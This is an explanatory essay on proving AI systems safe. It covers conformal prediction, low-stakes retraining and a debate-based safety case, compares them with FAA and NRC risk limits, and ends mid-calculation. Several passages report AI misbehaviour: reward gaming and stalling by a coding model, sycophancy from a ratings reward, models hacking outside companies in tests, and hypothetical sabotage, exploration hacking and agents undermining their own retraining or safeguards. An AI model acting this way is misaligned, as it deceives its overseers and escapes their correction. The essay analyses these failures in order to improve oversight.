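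Exchangeability fails when a developer updates the model, because the new version answers differently from the one that produced the calibration data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by limiting how far a new model can depart from an old one with a known safety record. If the new model is never more than twice as likely as the old one to give any particular answer, its chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt is at most double the old model's. The method uses data from the old model to decide how large a change to allow.

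The limit on the change from the old model to the new one applies to every prompt, so a developer who already knew the old model was safe on each prompt would learn something about how the new model behaves on each one. But Prinster and colleagues guarantee only a limit on expected harm across prompts, and they assume the world around the model stays the same.

### Adjusting to change during operation

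Other conformal methods drop the assumption of exchangeability and keep adjusting as results come in. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, consider a system that repeatedly predicts a range of values, such as the range in which a patient's next blood sugar reading will fall. An error occurs when the true value is outside the range. If α is the target error rate and αₜ is the setting for round t, the update is

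αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the adjustment. After an error, αₜ falls and the next range becomes wider. After a correct prediction, αₜ rises slightly and the next range becomes narrower.

Gibbs and Candès prove that after T rounds, whatever the data, the share of errors differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a 1 percent target, a starting value of 1 percent and a step size of 0.005, the difference after 20,000 rounds is at most about one percentage point. It shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

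The errors can still come all in a row. With these settings, each correct prediction raises αₜ by 0.00005 and each error lowers it by 0.00495. Suppose the patient is so stable that even narrow ranges are right 19,800 times in a row. By then αₜ has reached 1, and the ranges have shrunk to almost nothing. If the patient's condition suddenly changes, the method can make about 200 errors in a row before αₜ returns to zero and the ranges become wide enough to include any value. That is about 200 errors in 20,000 rounds, which is the 1 percent error rate that the method guarantees.

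Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that their bound on the long-run average provides "no information" about the error rate at a single step. They prove that the error rate at each step is also close to the target on average if conditions change slowly. But a patient most needs the prediction to be right when conditions change suddenly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also describes the method's guarantee as weaker than the usual one.

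In practice, the method can do much better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of share prices with a 10 percent error target. Its error rate stayed close to the target over two-year periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed setting failed. But two years contain about 500 trading days, so all 50 permitted errors could fall within ten weeks. The method also requires the true outcome after every round. This is available for share prices, but the harm from a chatbot's medical advice may take months to appear and may never be traced to the chatbot.

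### A limit that applies at every moment

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) try to rule out early clusters of errors. Their main example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5 percent of the medical chatbot answers it releases to fail an automatic check for errors such as wrong doses. The limit applies at every moment to this hospital's own answers, so the hospital cannot average its results with other hospitals' or offset a bad week with good results later.

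Their method, CSA, releases an answer if the model seems confident enough. To measure confidence, it has the model answer each question five times and checks how often the answers agree. It then tests 15 possible cut-offs by means of an imaginary bet on each. Let X be −α if an answer within the cut-off passes the check, 1 − α if it fails, and 0 if the answer is outside the cut-off. After every answer, the method multiplies the fund for that cut-off by

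1 − bX,

where b is the size of the bet. With a 5 percent limit and a bet of 0.5, every pass multiplies the fund by 1.025 and every failure multiplies it by 0.525.

If the true failure rate for a cut-off is at or above the limit, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the fund ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ (Ville's inequality). A fund that grows that large is therefore strong evidence that the cut-off is safe, however often the hospital checks the results. CSA uses the loosest cut-off that has passed this test and releases nothing if none has.

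If the hospital allows a total error probability of 5 percent for the 15 cut-offs, a fund must grow about 494-fold. At a fixed bet of 0.5, that takes about 250 passes in a row, and each failure cancels the gain from 26 passes. For a limit of one in a million, it would take about 12 million passes in a row. Continuous checking therefore still requires a large number of trials, as the rule of three does.

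Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the share of released answers that fail stays below α plus an allowance at every moment. The allowance shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. Some allowance is unavoidable, because if the first released answer fails, the failure rate at that moment is 100 percent. In their benchmark tests, the allowance was between 1.2 and 3.0 percentage points. They assume that looser cut-offs are riskier and that the model's failure rate does not drift too far between checks.

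They first replayed recorded answers to questions in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics. In 480 runs, CSA never exceeded the limit. At the limits they highlight, from 5 to 25 percent, it released 53 percent of answers on average. On one set of medical exam questions, the model was wrong 31.5 percent of the time. CSA released 39 percent of its answers, and 11.4 percent of those were wrong. CSA also stayed within the limit in 100 runs based on models that were still learning during the test.

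They then arranged questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders. For each method, the table shows the number of orders in which it ever exceeded the limit and the number in which it released nothing.

| Method | Exceeded the limit | Released nothing |
|---|---|---|
| CSA | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Releasing every answer | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

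CSA was the only method that never exceeded the limit. But it released no answers in more than half of the settings, so the paper's abstract is wrong to claim that it kept releasing them in every setting. A hospital might accept a chatbot that withholds half of its answers, but not one that withholds all of them.

CSA also depends on an automatic check that is always right about the errors it covers, and it does not cover harm outside the check's scope. If the check can run before an answer goes out, it is simpler for the hospital to withhold every answer that fails. CSA is therefore worth using mainly where checking first would take too long or be too expensive.

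Even CSA limits only a running average, so it does not limit the risk of each answer. A hospital that had released 10,000 answers without a failure could release 500 bad ones in a row and still have a failure rate of 4.8 percent. Low-risk questions can also offset high-risk ones, as they can under any limit on an average.

### Why data alone cannot cover every context

No statistical method can show from data alone that a standard met on average is also met in every case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95 percent of patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25. Patients would prefer a 95 percent guarantee for people with their own age, symptoms and family history.

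Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee 95 percent accuracy for essentially every possible patient, whatever the true pattern in the data. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, a method with this guarantee must produce predicted ranges with infinite expected length for almost all patients. Such ranges would be too wide to tell a doctor how much a patient's blood pressure will change.

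No two patients are exactly alike, so a doctor has never seen a new patient's exact combination of characteristics before. Data from similar patients cannot rule out a very different risk for this one. A filter for harmful answers has the same problem with a new prompt. Without some assumption about how prompts resemble each other, a clean record on a billion other prompts does not bound the risk of the new one.

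Barber and colleagues studied a weaker promise, in which the doctor guarantees 95 percent accuracy for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, however anyone defines the group. One way to keep that promise is to be right for 99.5 percent of all patients. Even if all the errors fell on a single tenth of patients, the error rate in that group would be 5 percent (0.5/10). They proved that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions. To protect every group of that size, the doctor must lower the average error limit from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which usually means much wider ranges.

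A developer can obtain a guarantee for each group it names in advance. With 1,000 groups and a 1 percent limit, conformal risk control needs at least 99 examples from each group, or 99,000 in total. With a limit of one in a million, it needs about a billion examples in total. Barber and colleagues show that the groups may also overlap, provided the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. But each guarantee covers only the average within its group, so the calculation won't reveal a dangerous group that the developer overlooked.

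Developers can show more if they make assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes several methods that relax the guarantee or assume more about the data, such as a known form for the distribution of errors. Such an assumption may be reasonable for blood pressure, which tends to change gradually with age. It is riskier for language models, since a model that almost never answers a question harmfully may often do so when the question is paraphrased.

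A developer can also limit the harm of every action through the system's design. If an AI agent cannot spend more than $50 without a person's approval, the expected financial loss from any one unapproved payment is at most $50, regardless of the prompt or how often the agent makes mistakes. The developer has to show that the spending control works and that the agent cannot get around it, for example by splitting a large payment into many small ones.

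## When errors can be corrected before they do lasting damage

In this section, a deployment means one decision by an AI system, such as one answer or one payment. If all of a system's mistakes are small, and the developer keeps retraining it on the cases it gets wrong, there is a strong technical argument for judging it by its average performance rather than by each deployment. A spending limit on an AI agent, for example, keeps each of its mistakes small enough to repair.

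### The low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the argument in 2021. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small group of the system's decisions matters little. A system trained on past cases may fail on new kinds of cases, but in a low-stakes setting the developer can collect those cases and retrain the system before the failures add up to much. The developer therefore doesn't have to foresee every difficult case.

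Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use his formal definition. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, assuming the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the latency, meaning the number of decisions before retraining takes account of a given case. A setting is low-stakes if ρk, roughly the most harm the system can do before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake. The aim is that over T decisions, the total loss compared with a well-behaved system is at most a constant multiple of

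ρ × k × √T.

The total is the sum of the losses from individual decisions, because each decision is compared with the best one available at that point, after any earlier mistakes. A standard theorem limits this sum to a multiple of √T if the training problem is convex, which roughly means that small corrections always lead towards the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect a similar result.

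Suppose one decision can cost at most $10 and the latency is 100 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the limit on the total loss is $1 million after a million decisions, or $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. As with adaptive conformal inference, the errors may come in clusters, but here any 100 decisions in a row can cost at most $1,000.

The argument for an averaged standard therefore assumes that the condition on ρk holds in every short run of decisions, not just on average. Someone has to show that the system meets this condition before anyone can rely on the mean.

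### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day for an online retailer. The retailer changes its returns policy, and the agent starts getting 2 percent of requests wrong, or 200 a day. Each error costs $20 to put right, and staff need five days to notice the pattern and retrain the agent. The total harm is

200 errors a day × $20 × 5 days = $20,000.

If the policy changes every month, the yearly loss is $240,000, or about 7 cents for each of 3.65 million requests. An agent that saves the retailer a dollar per request is still well worth using. A strict limit on the risk of each request would stop the agent from handling the new cases it learns from.

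Now suppose the agent pays suppliers, and each error sends $200,000 to an account from which nobody can recover it. The agent makes as many errors per day as before and takes just as long to correct, but the loss before retraining is $200 million. A retailer with $50 million would run out of money on the second day, three days before the improved agent was ready.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) explains why the usual theory of learning by trial and error does not cover irreparable mistakes. The theory aims to bring the average loss per decision down to zero, which still allows very damaging mistakes if they become rare enough. When a mistake is irreparable, the chance of making one across all decisions has to stay small.

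The gap between the two aims can be enormous. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 2 at the first decision, 1 in 3 at the second, 1 in 4 at the third and so on. Over 999 decisions the average chance is about 0.65 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the chance of getting through all 999 without a catastrophe is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 999/1,000 = 1/1,000.

Plaut and colleagues propose instead an agent that asks a human mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn a reward.

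These results assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. A drug dose that suits one patient may kill another who differs only in having an allergy, so the assumption holds only if the measure of similarity treats the allergy as a large difference.

### Objections to the low-stakes assumption

The low-stakes setting excludes the failures that many people fear most, in which an AI system does something sudden and irreversible. Christiano presents this setting as an easier part of the alignment problem that is worth solving first. He adds that it can still be dangerous, because even if safeguards split every large change into thousands of small steps, an AI system could make the world steadily worse if people did not understand their combined effect.

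Another objection is that retraining shifts the difficulty from the model to whoever scores its decisions. The model no longer has to handle new cases correctly at the first attempt, but the scorer has to judge them correctly, because retraining on wrong scores reinforces the errors.

Critics also worry that the assumption could favour training methods that themselves create high stakes. Christiano replies that the assumption is about the task, so a developer whose method makes a harmless task dangerous cannot rely on it. He concedes that the formal definition does not fully enforce this, because how much harm a decision can do depends partly on how the developer trains the system.

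The benchmark in the mathematical argument is the best model that training could readily find, but a hospital or retailer wants to know whether the system is better than the people or software it would replace. A system could come close to that benchmark and still do worse than an experienced clerk.

### Retraining in practice

Some companies already retrain models on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer. The company converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Users currently react within about an hour of a suggested edit. In a comparison test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

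Retraining also created new errors. The developers at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost no points for code it had not written. The developers found and fixed both problems, but each fix required a person to notice that the scoring was wrong.

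A model trained on a faulty reward can pass ordinary tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. One likely cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model did well in automated tests and trial users liked it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

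OpenAI began releasing the new version of the model on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and by Sunday its flattery was clearly a problem. The company changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. The correction was fast, but more training on the same ratings might have made the flattery worse. Restoring the old version also could not undo anything users had done on the new version's advice.

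An AI model can make millions of decisions in the few hours before an error is corrected. Cursor reports that Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. If a model with that much traffic were updated every five hours, it would answer about 83 million requests between updates. If one in a million did serious harm, that would be about 83 harmful responses before the next update. Five hours is short enough for bad code suggestions, which programmers can reject, but could be far too long for payments or medical orders.

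### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case that uses the low-stakes setting. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs covers a hypothetical AI agent, somewhat more capable than people, that does AI research inside a company. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

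The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. (A second copy of the agent advises staff but cannot run code, and would need a separate argument.)

People may be unable to check such an agent's work unaided, so the developers train it by debate. Two AI debaters argue over whether an answer is right, narrowing the dispute to a small point that a human judge, or a model that imitates one, can settle. Training rewards the winner. The developers hope that honest answers win because an opponent can expose false ones. The safety case depends on four claims.

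The first claim is that training has taught the debaters to play close to their best, so that neither could gain much by changing strategy. Here Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a debater never tries a strong move, such as pointing out a particular flaw, and so training never reinforces it. They want evidence that no strong moves remain untried, but nobody yet knows how to get it. One critic in the comments on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that a complete solution would be almost as hard as aligning the AI.

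The second claim is that debaters who play well are honest, apart from a small share of mistakes, ε′. To support it, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal but impractical procedure in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. Debate has to reach almost the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure's answers have to be mostly true. Either condition could fail. A debater might win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time, or the judges might share a bias, which would not cancel out over many debates as their random mistakes should.

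The third claim is that the error rate stays below a slightly higher level, ε, once the agent is in use. The developers keep putting its answers and actions through debate and retrain it every k steps with the same scoring. If new kinds of questions raise the error rate, retraining should bring it back down. It will not reach zero, however. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss could be limited to a multiple of

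ρk√T + ρε′T.

If the maximum loss is $10 per decision and ε′ is 1 percent, the second term adds 10 cents per decision no matter how long training continues.

The fourth claim is that an agent with this error rate cannot do unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues cannot tell which errors the judges will miss, so they assume every error is as harmful as a hostile agent could make it. They argue that successful sabotage would still take at least Z bad actions. The agent would have to falsify its research without the judges noticing, and the finished paper would have to survive repeated debates by a separately trained checker. If the agent is unlikely to manage Z bad actions in one run, the setting is low-stakes.

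Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 percent and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. The agent would take 10 bad actions per run on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about 1 in 5 million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in two runs and took 30 bad actions in the third would have the same average error rate. The fourth claim therefore needs a limit on the error rate in each run, or good evidence that errors do not cluster. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs, but does not prevent errors from clustering within a run.

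Marie Davidsen Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, conceded that the fourth claim is the weakest part of the sketch. She wrote that the safeguards might not stay in place because the agent could interfere with its own retraining or persuade people to relax the safeguards. She thought other controls could handle these problems for a time, while debate caught subtler sabotage.

### What fails when the stakes are high

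Buhl and colleagues state that their third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings. The fourth fails by definition, since a few bad actions are enough to cause disaster, and the third fails because retraining comes too late. The developer would then need assurance before release that the agent would keep behaving well after training and would handle new situations on the first attempt.

They suggest two ways forward. One is to debate proposed actions before the agent carries them out. The agent could generate many candidates, and the system could discard those that lose the debate. This might repair the third claim, but it would only partly repair the fourth, because a single action that wrongly passes could still be disastrous.

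The other approach is to build on the evidence for the first two claims. A method for finding the circumstances in which a model behaves badly could reveal exploration hacking and supply realistic training cases before release. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that judges miss severe errors less often, which would leave mostly minor ones. They are far from confident in either approach.

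They also hope that carefully contained agents could do the research needed to make later, high-stakes systems safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which three of the same researchers co-wrote, explains how this could go wrong even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything. It points out that developers cannot safely put an advanced AI system in a dangerous situation to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. If they misinterpret that evidence, they may find out only after they have released a dangerous system.

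Such mistakes may also escape review. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Ten studies might all point to the next system being safe because they share a false assumption. An agent's individual research actions can therefore be low-stakes even when people base a high-stakes decision on them.

### How a regulator could tell

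People can disagree about the stakes of the same activity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends treating AI research and development as high-stakes, but Buhl and colleagues argue that their isolated research agent is in a low-stakes setting. The *Playbook* counts a setting as high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and if complexity or lack of time could turn it into a chain of failures. By this test, an AI system that transcribes old military documents is low-stakes and one that helps select targets is not. Buhl and colleagues judge the stakes by how much the agent can do, given its safeguards, before the next correction. The *Playbook*'s test is easier to apply, but a regulator who used it alone would ignore how effectively a developer had contained its system.

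A regulator could estimate ρk by asking for the largest loss one decision could cause and the number of decisions that all copies make before a fix reaches them. The table shows such estimates for the retailer's agent, with one factor changed at a time.

| Case | Harm before correction if 2% of decisions are wrong | Harm if every decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original refund agent | $20,000 | $1 million |
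| Correction takes a year | $1.46 million | $73 million |
| 1,000 retailers use the same agent | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Each error costs $200,000 | $200 million | $10 billion |

The last column does not depend on an estimated error rate, which may be wrong for new cases or for an agent that misbehaves deliberately. If the retailer could survive losing $1 million, its refund agent is low-stakes even if every decision goes wrong for five days. This test is too strict for many useful systems, but a developer who wants to rely on the middle column instead should have to show why errors would not suddenly become much more common.

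The regulator has to count copies because they can share a flaw. In the third row, for example, each retailer alone would report an expected loss of only $20,000, but the total could exceed $20 million if the copies overloaded the same bank or supplier. Retraining helps only if the developer can quickly update every copy, including any that customers run on their own computers.

Detection is often the slowest part of a correction. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during security tests as early as April 2026, but that the company found out only when it audited its test records in July. *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (BTPM, 2026) reports that the affected companies had not noticed either. Even if a developer had promised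 to retrain within a day of finding a problem, this one would have gone uncorrected for about three months.

A regulator should measure the delay from the first error to its correction. It can do this by planting harmless errors without warning the operator's staff and timing how long the staff take to find and fix them. These drills cover only the kinds of error that someone has thought of, so the measured delay is a minimum for unfamiliar errors.

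Slow harms are harder to test for. If an AI tutor gradually weakens pupils' ability to work alone, the damage may take years to appear, and until then the developer can retrain the tutor only on substitutes such as pupils' ratings. Christiano accepts that some feedback will take years, and settles for a system that does as well as possible by the best estimates available at the time. A regulator has less reason to accept those estimates when the developer profits from favourable ones. Feedback may also take longer as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on future coding agents only every few hours or less often.

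A regulator can also directly limit the damage that errors can do. The *Playbook* recommends giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires, which reduces the harm a single decision can do. Releasing an update to 1 percent of users first cuts the number of decisions at risk by a factor of 100, provided the developer waits long enough for errors to show up before releasing it to everyone else.

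## Aircraft and reactors, where an average limit is paired with a limit on temporary risk

Airliners and nuclear reactors depend on backups, so both become temporarily more dangerous when a backup fails. An average over a year or a whole fleet can hide these periods, because long stretches of normal operation offset them. Regulators in both industries therefore limit temporary risk as well as average risk. In this section, a deployment means one flight, one period of reactor operation or, for AI, one task.

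### The limit of one in a billion

The FAA requires every catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is one that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. For manufacturers who calculate probabilities, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) interprets the phrase as an average of about 1 in a billion per flight hour. The average limit is looser for less severe failures, at about 1 in 10 million per hour for those that could kill a few passengers and about 1 in 100,000 for those that might only injure them.

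The figure of one in a billion comes from British regulators' work on Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them resulted from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that such faults should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible fault to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

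1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The limit is therefore one share of a risk budget, and its size depends on the assumed number of shares. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, all at the limit, would have five times the intended total risk. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but it does not treat the figure as a target for the accident rate.

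Besides meeting the average limit, manufacturers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic. A catastrophe then requires at least two failures, which is strong protection as long as someone notices the first one.

### Average risk and specific risk

Suppose an aircraft has a main valve and a backup, and the backup jams without setting off a warning. The aircraft flies normally on the main valve, so nobody knows about the jam until a mechanic inspects the backup. Until then, one more failure could bring the aircraft down. The FAA calls the jam a latent failure, meaning one that isn't apparent when it happens.

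The FAA's *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issue Area* (2006) called the danger in such periods specific risk, defined as "the risk to which an airplane is exposed under certain conditions", such as after a latent failure, and distinguished it from average risk. Earlier working groups on flight controls, engines and other systems had recommended different ways of handling specific risk. The FAA asked a new group to find a consistent approach and to examine whether a latent failure should ever be allowed to leave an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe.

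In its report, which accompanies the FAA's *Transport Airplane and Engine (TAE) Issues Area Meeting Minutes* (2008), the new group described specific risk as the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition. The group was concerned about flights on which one more failure would be catastrophic and flights whose risk exceeded the limits normally applied to average risk. It looked at known defects as well as hidden ones, because airlines may fly with certain equipment not working if it is on an approved list.

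The approved list caused the most controversy. Sarah Knife of GE Aviation worried that the group's detailed treatment would lead regulators to expect a numerical analysis. Web Heath of Boeing warned that manufacturers might obtain approval for aircraft to fly regularly with broken equipment, which was not the purpose of the list. Heath's objection applies to any limit on temporary risk, since an operator may treat the limit as an allowance to use up. Knife and another Boeing representative also questioned whether the group had reached a consensus. The committee still accepted the report without dissent, and Boeing voted for it.

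### The 2024 rule on hidden failures

The FAA changed its regulations 16 years later. Its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the old rules did not stop the agency from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure could combine with another failure to cause a catastrophe. Weak design standards for latent failures had already contributed to some accidents and incidents.

Section 25.1309(b)(4) of the new rule covers every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome. The manufacturer must eliminate each one if practical, for example by adding a sensor that warns the crew. Otherwise, it must minimise the time that the failure can go unnoticed.

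Section 25.1309(b)(5) is stricter and applies when two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical. It must also meet two numerical limits:

- **Remaining risk:** once a latent failure has occurred, the average probability of catastrophe from all further failures must be "remote", which the guidance interprets as about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
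- **Latency:** the probability that the latent failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000. If several latent failures would each be catastrophic in combination with the same second failure, their probabilities must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The limit of one in a billion on the average still applies.

### A hidden failure that passes on average

Suppose the backup valve jams on average once per million flight hours, and mechanics inspect it every 10,000 hours. The main valve fails on average once per 10 million hours, and the crew notices immediately if it does. If neither valve works, the aircraft crashes.

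The probability that the backup has jammed grows steadily after each inspection. Just before the next one, it is about

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100.

The mean over the whole interval is half of that, or 1 in 200. The average probability of a crash is therefore

1/200 × 1/10,000,000 = 5 in 10 billion per flight hour.

This is half the allowed average, so the design meets that limit. But it fails the latency limit, because 1 in 100 is ten times the allowed 1 in 1,000.

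In a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, at different stages between inspections, about five are flying with a jammed backup at any time. Each of the five has a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing per hour, which is 200 times the fleet average. The average stays low because the other 995 still have a working backup.

The manufacturer can meet the latency limit by having mechanics inspect the valve every 1,000 hours. The table compares that solution with two other designs, assuming in all three cases that further protection is impractical.

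| Design | Average risk per hour | Risk per hour after the latent failure | Chance of latent failure just before inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | – |
| Inspection every 10,000 hours | 0.5 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | Fails on latency |
| Inspection every 1,000 hours | 0.05 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | Passes |
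| Very reliable backup, unreliable main valve | 0.5 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Fails on remaining risk |
| Both valves at the temporary limits | 5 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Fails on average |

Each limit rejects a design that the other two would accept. The limit on remaining risk is the closest to a per-deployment standard, since it applies to an aircraft that already has the latent failure. The FAA's conditional test for launches similarly applies to a rocket that has already failed. The limit on remaining risk is also 10,000 times looser than the limit on the average. The FAA accepts a much higher risk on a few flights than it would on all of them, provided such flights are rare enough.

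The original design would have met an ordinary per-deployment limit of one in a billion per hour, because nobody knows which aircraft have a jammed backup. Even on the last flight before an inspection, the estimated risk is 1/100 × 1/10,000,000, or one in a billion per hour. The design fails the 2024 rule because that rule separately limits the chance that the backup has jammed, however reliable the main valve is.

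The latency limit also gives some protection against bad estimates. If the main valve failed 100 times as often as the manufacturer believed, the average risk with inspections every 10,000 hours would be 50 times its limit. With inspections every 1,000 hours, it would be five times its limit.

The FAA uses the same approach for jammed flight controls, but without estimating how often they jam. The manufacturer must assume that a control surface, such as the rudder, is stuck in a position it normally reaches in flight. The combined probability of any further failures that would then prevent a safe landing must be 1 in 1,000 or less.

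### The industry's objections

The FAA originally proposed to apply the 1-in-1,000 latency limit to every significant latent failure, except where meeting it was impractical. The electronics company Garmin objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures had to occur before anything went wrong. Suppose a latent failure has a 1 in 10 chance of being present but is dangerous only if three other independent parts also fail, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per flight. The chance of all four failures is 1 in 10 trillion, so frequent inspections would prevent almost no accidents.

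The FAA agreed and removed the number from (b)(4). It pointed out that the working group had recommended a numerical limit only for catastrophic pairs of failures, which (b)(5) covers. The guidance still accepts 1 in 1,000 as one way to show that a manufacturer has minimised the time a failure can stay hidden. It also says that a longer interval between inspections may be safer when a check requires complicated work, because mechanics are more likely to make a mistake beside the runway than in a suitable maintenance facility.

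Garmin also obtained an exemption from (b)(4) for systems that would meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures even if the latent failure had already occurred. A manufacturer that assumes the latent failure is present does not need to estimate how long it lasts. The valves in the example would not qualify, because with the backup jammed, a single failure would cause a crash.

Boeing wanted the latency limit in (b)(5) to apply to each latent failure separately. The FAA adopted the European rule, which applies the limit to the sum of their probabilities. Suppose three latent failures each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being present, and any one of them would be catastrophic in combination with the same second failure. Boeing's wording would have allowed all three. The final rule does not allow them, because their combined probability of 1.5 in 1,000 exceeds the limit. If the probabilities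 were not added, a manufacturer could meet the limit with any number of latent failures that remove the same protection.

The most common complaint was that the proposal differed from the European rules, which had included similar limits since 2020. Almost every organisation that commented wanted the two sets of rules to match more closely, and the FAA rewrote much of its proposal for this reason. The companies' main concern was the cost of complying twice, since a manufacturer that sells aircraft in both markets must satisfy both sets of rules. Several companies asked for the European version of the limits on temporary risk.

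### Yearly risk at a nuclear reactor

The usual measure of average risk at a reactor is its core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that badly damage the fuel. Engineers estimate it by probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, work out which combinations of equipment failures would let each event damage the core, and add up the frequencies.

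The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains how to use these estimates in Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (current version 2018). The guide applies when a plant's owner asks to change the design or operating rules on which the plant's licence depends. It uses core damage frequency as a substitute for a nearby resident's risk of dying of cancer years after an accident, and the frequency of large, early releases of radioactive material as a substitute for the risk of dying soon after one. Under its safety goals, the NRC aims to keep each risk to about 0.1 percent of the comparable risks people already face.

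A change must not increase risk by more than a small amount. It must also preserve safety margins, keep several independent layers of protection, and either comply with existing regulations or come with a request for an exemption. The owner must then monitor its effects. The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases while still protecting the public adequately. It chose a stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry.

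### Temporary risk at a nuclear reactor

A reactor's yearly figure includes periods when safety equipment is out of service for repairs or tests. Technical specifications in the plant's licence limit how long each outage may last, a limit the NRC calls the completion time. If the work takes longer, the operator must shut down the reactor or take another prescribed step.

The NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2* (2021) is the current guide for requests to change these times. Its predecessor, the NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), applies the same five conditions as Guide 1.174. The 2011 version distinguishes permanent changes, which apply to every future outage of the equipment, from one-time changes, which cover a particular situation for a stated period, such as a repair that needs a few extra days.

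Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is normally 20 in a million per year. With one of its two emergency generators out of service, risk accumulates ten times as fast, at a rate of 200 in a million per year. Suppose also that the regulator limits the yearly figure to 100 in a million and allows any one outage to add no more than 1 in a million to the probability of core damage. (These limits are for illustration.) A three-day outage adds

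(200 − 20) × 3/365 ≈ 1.5 in a million.

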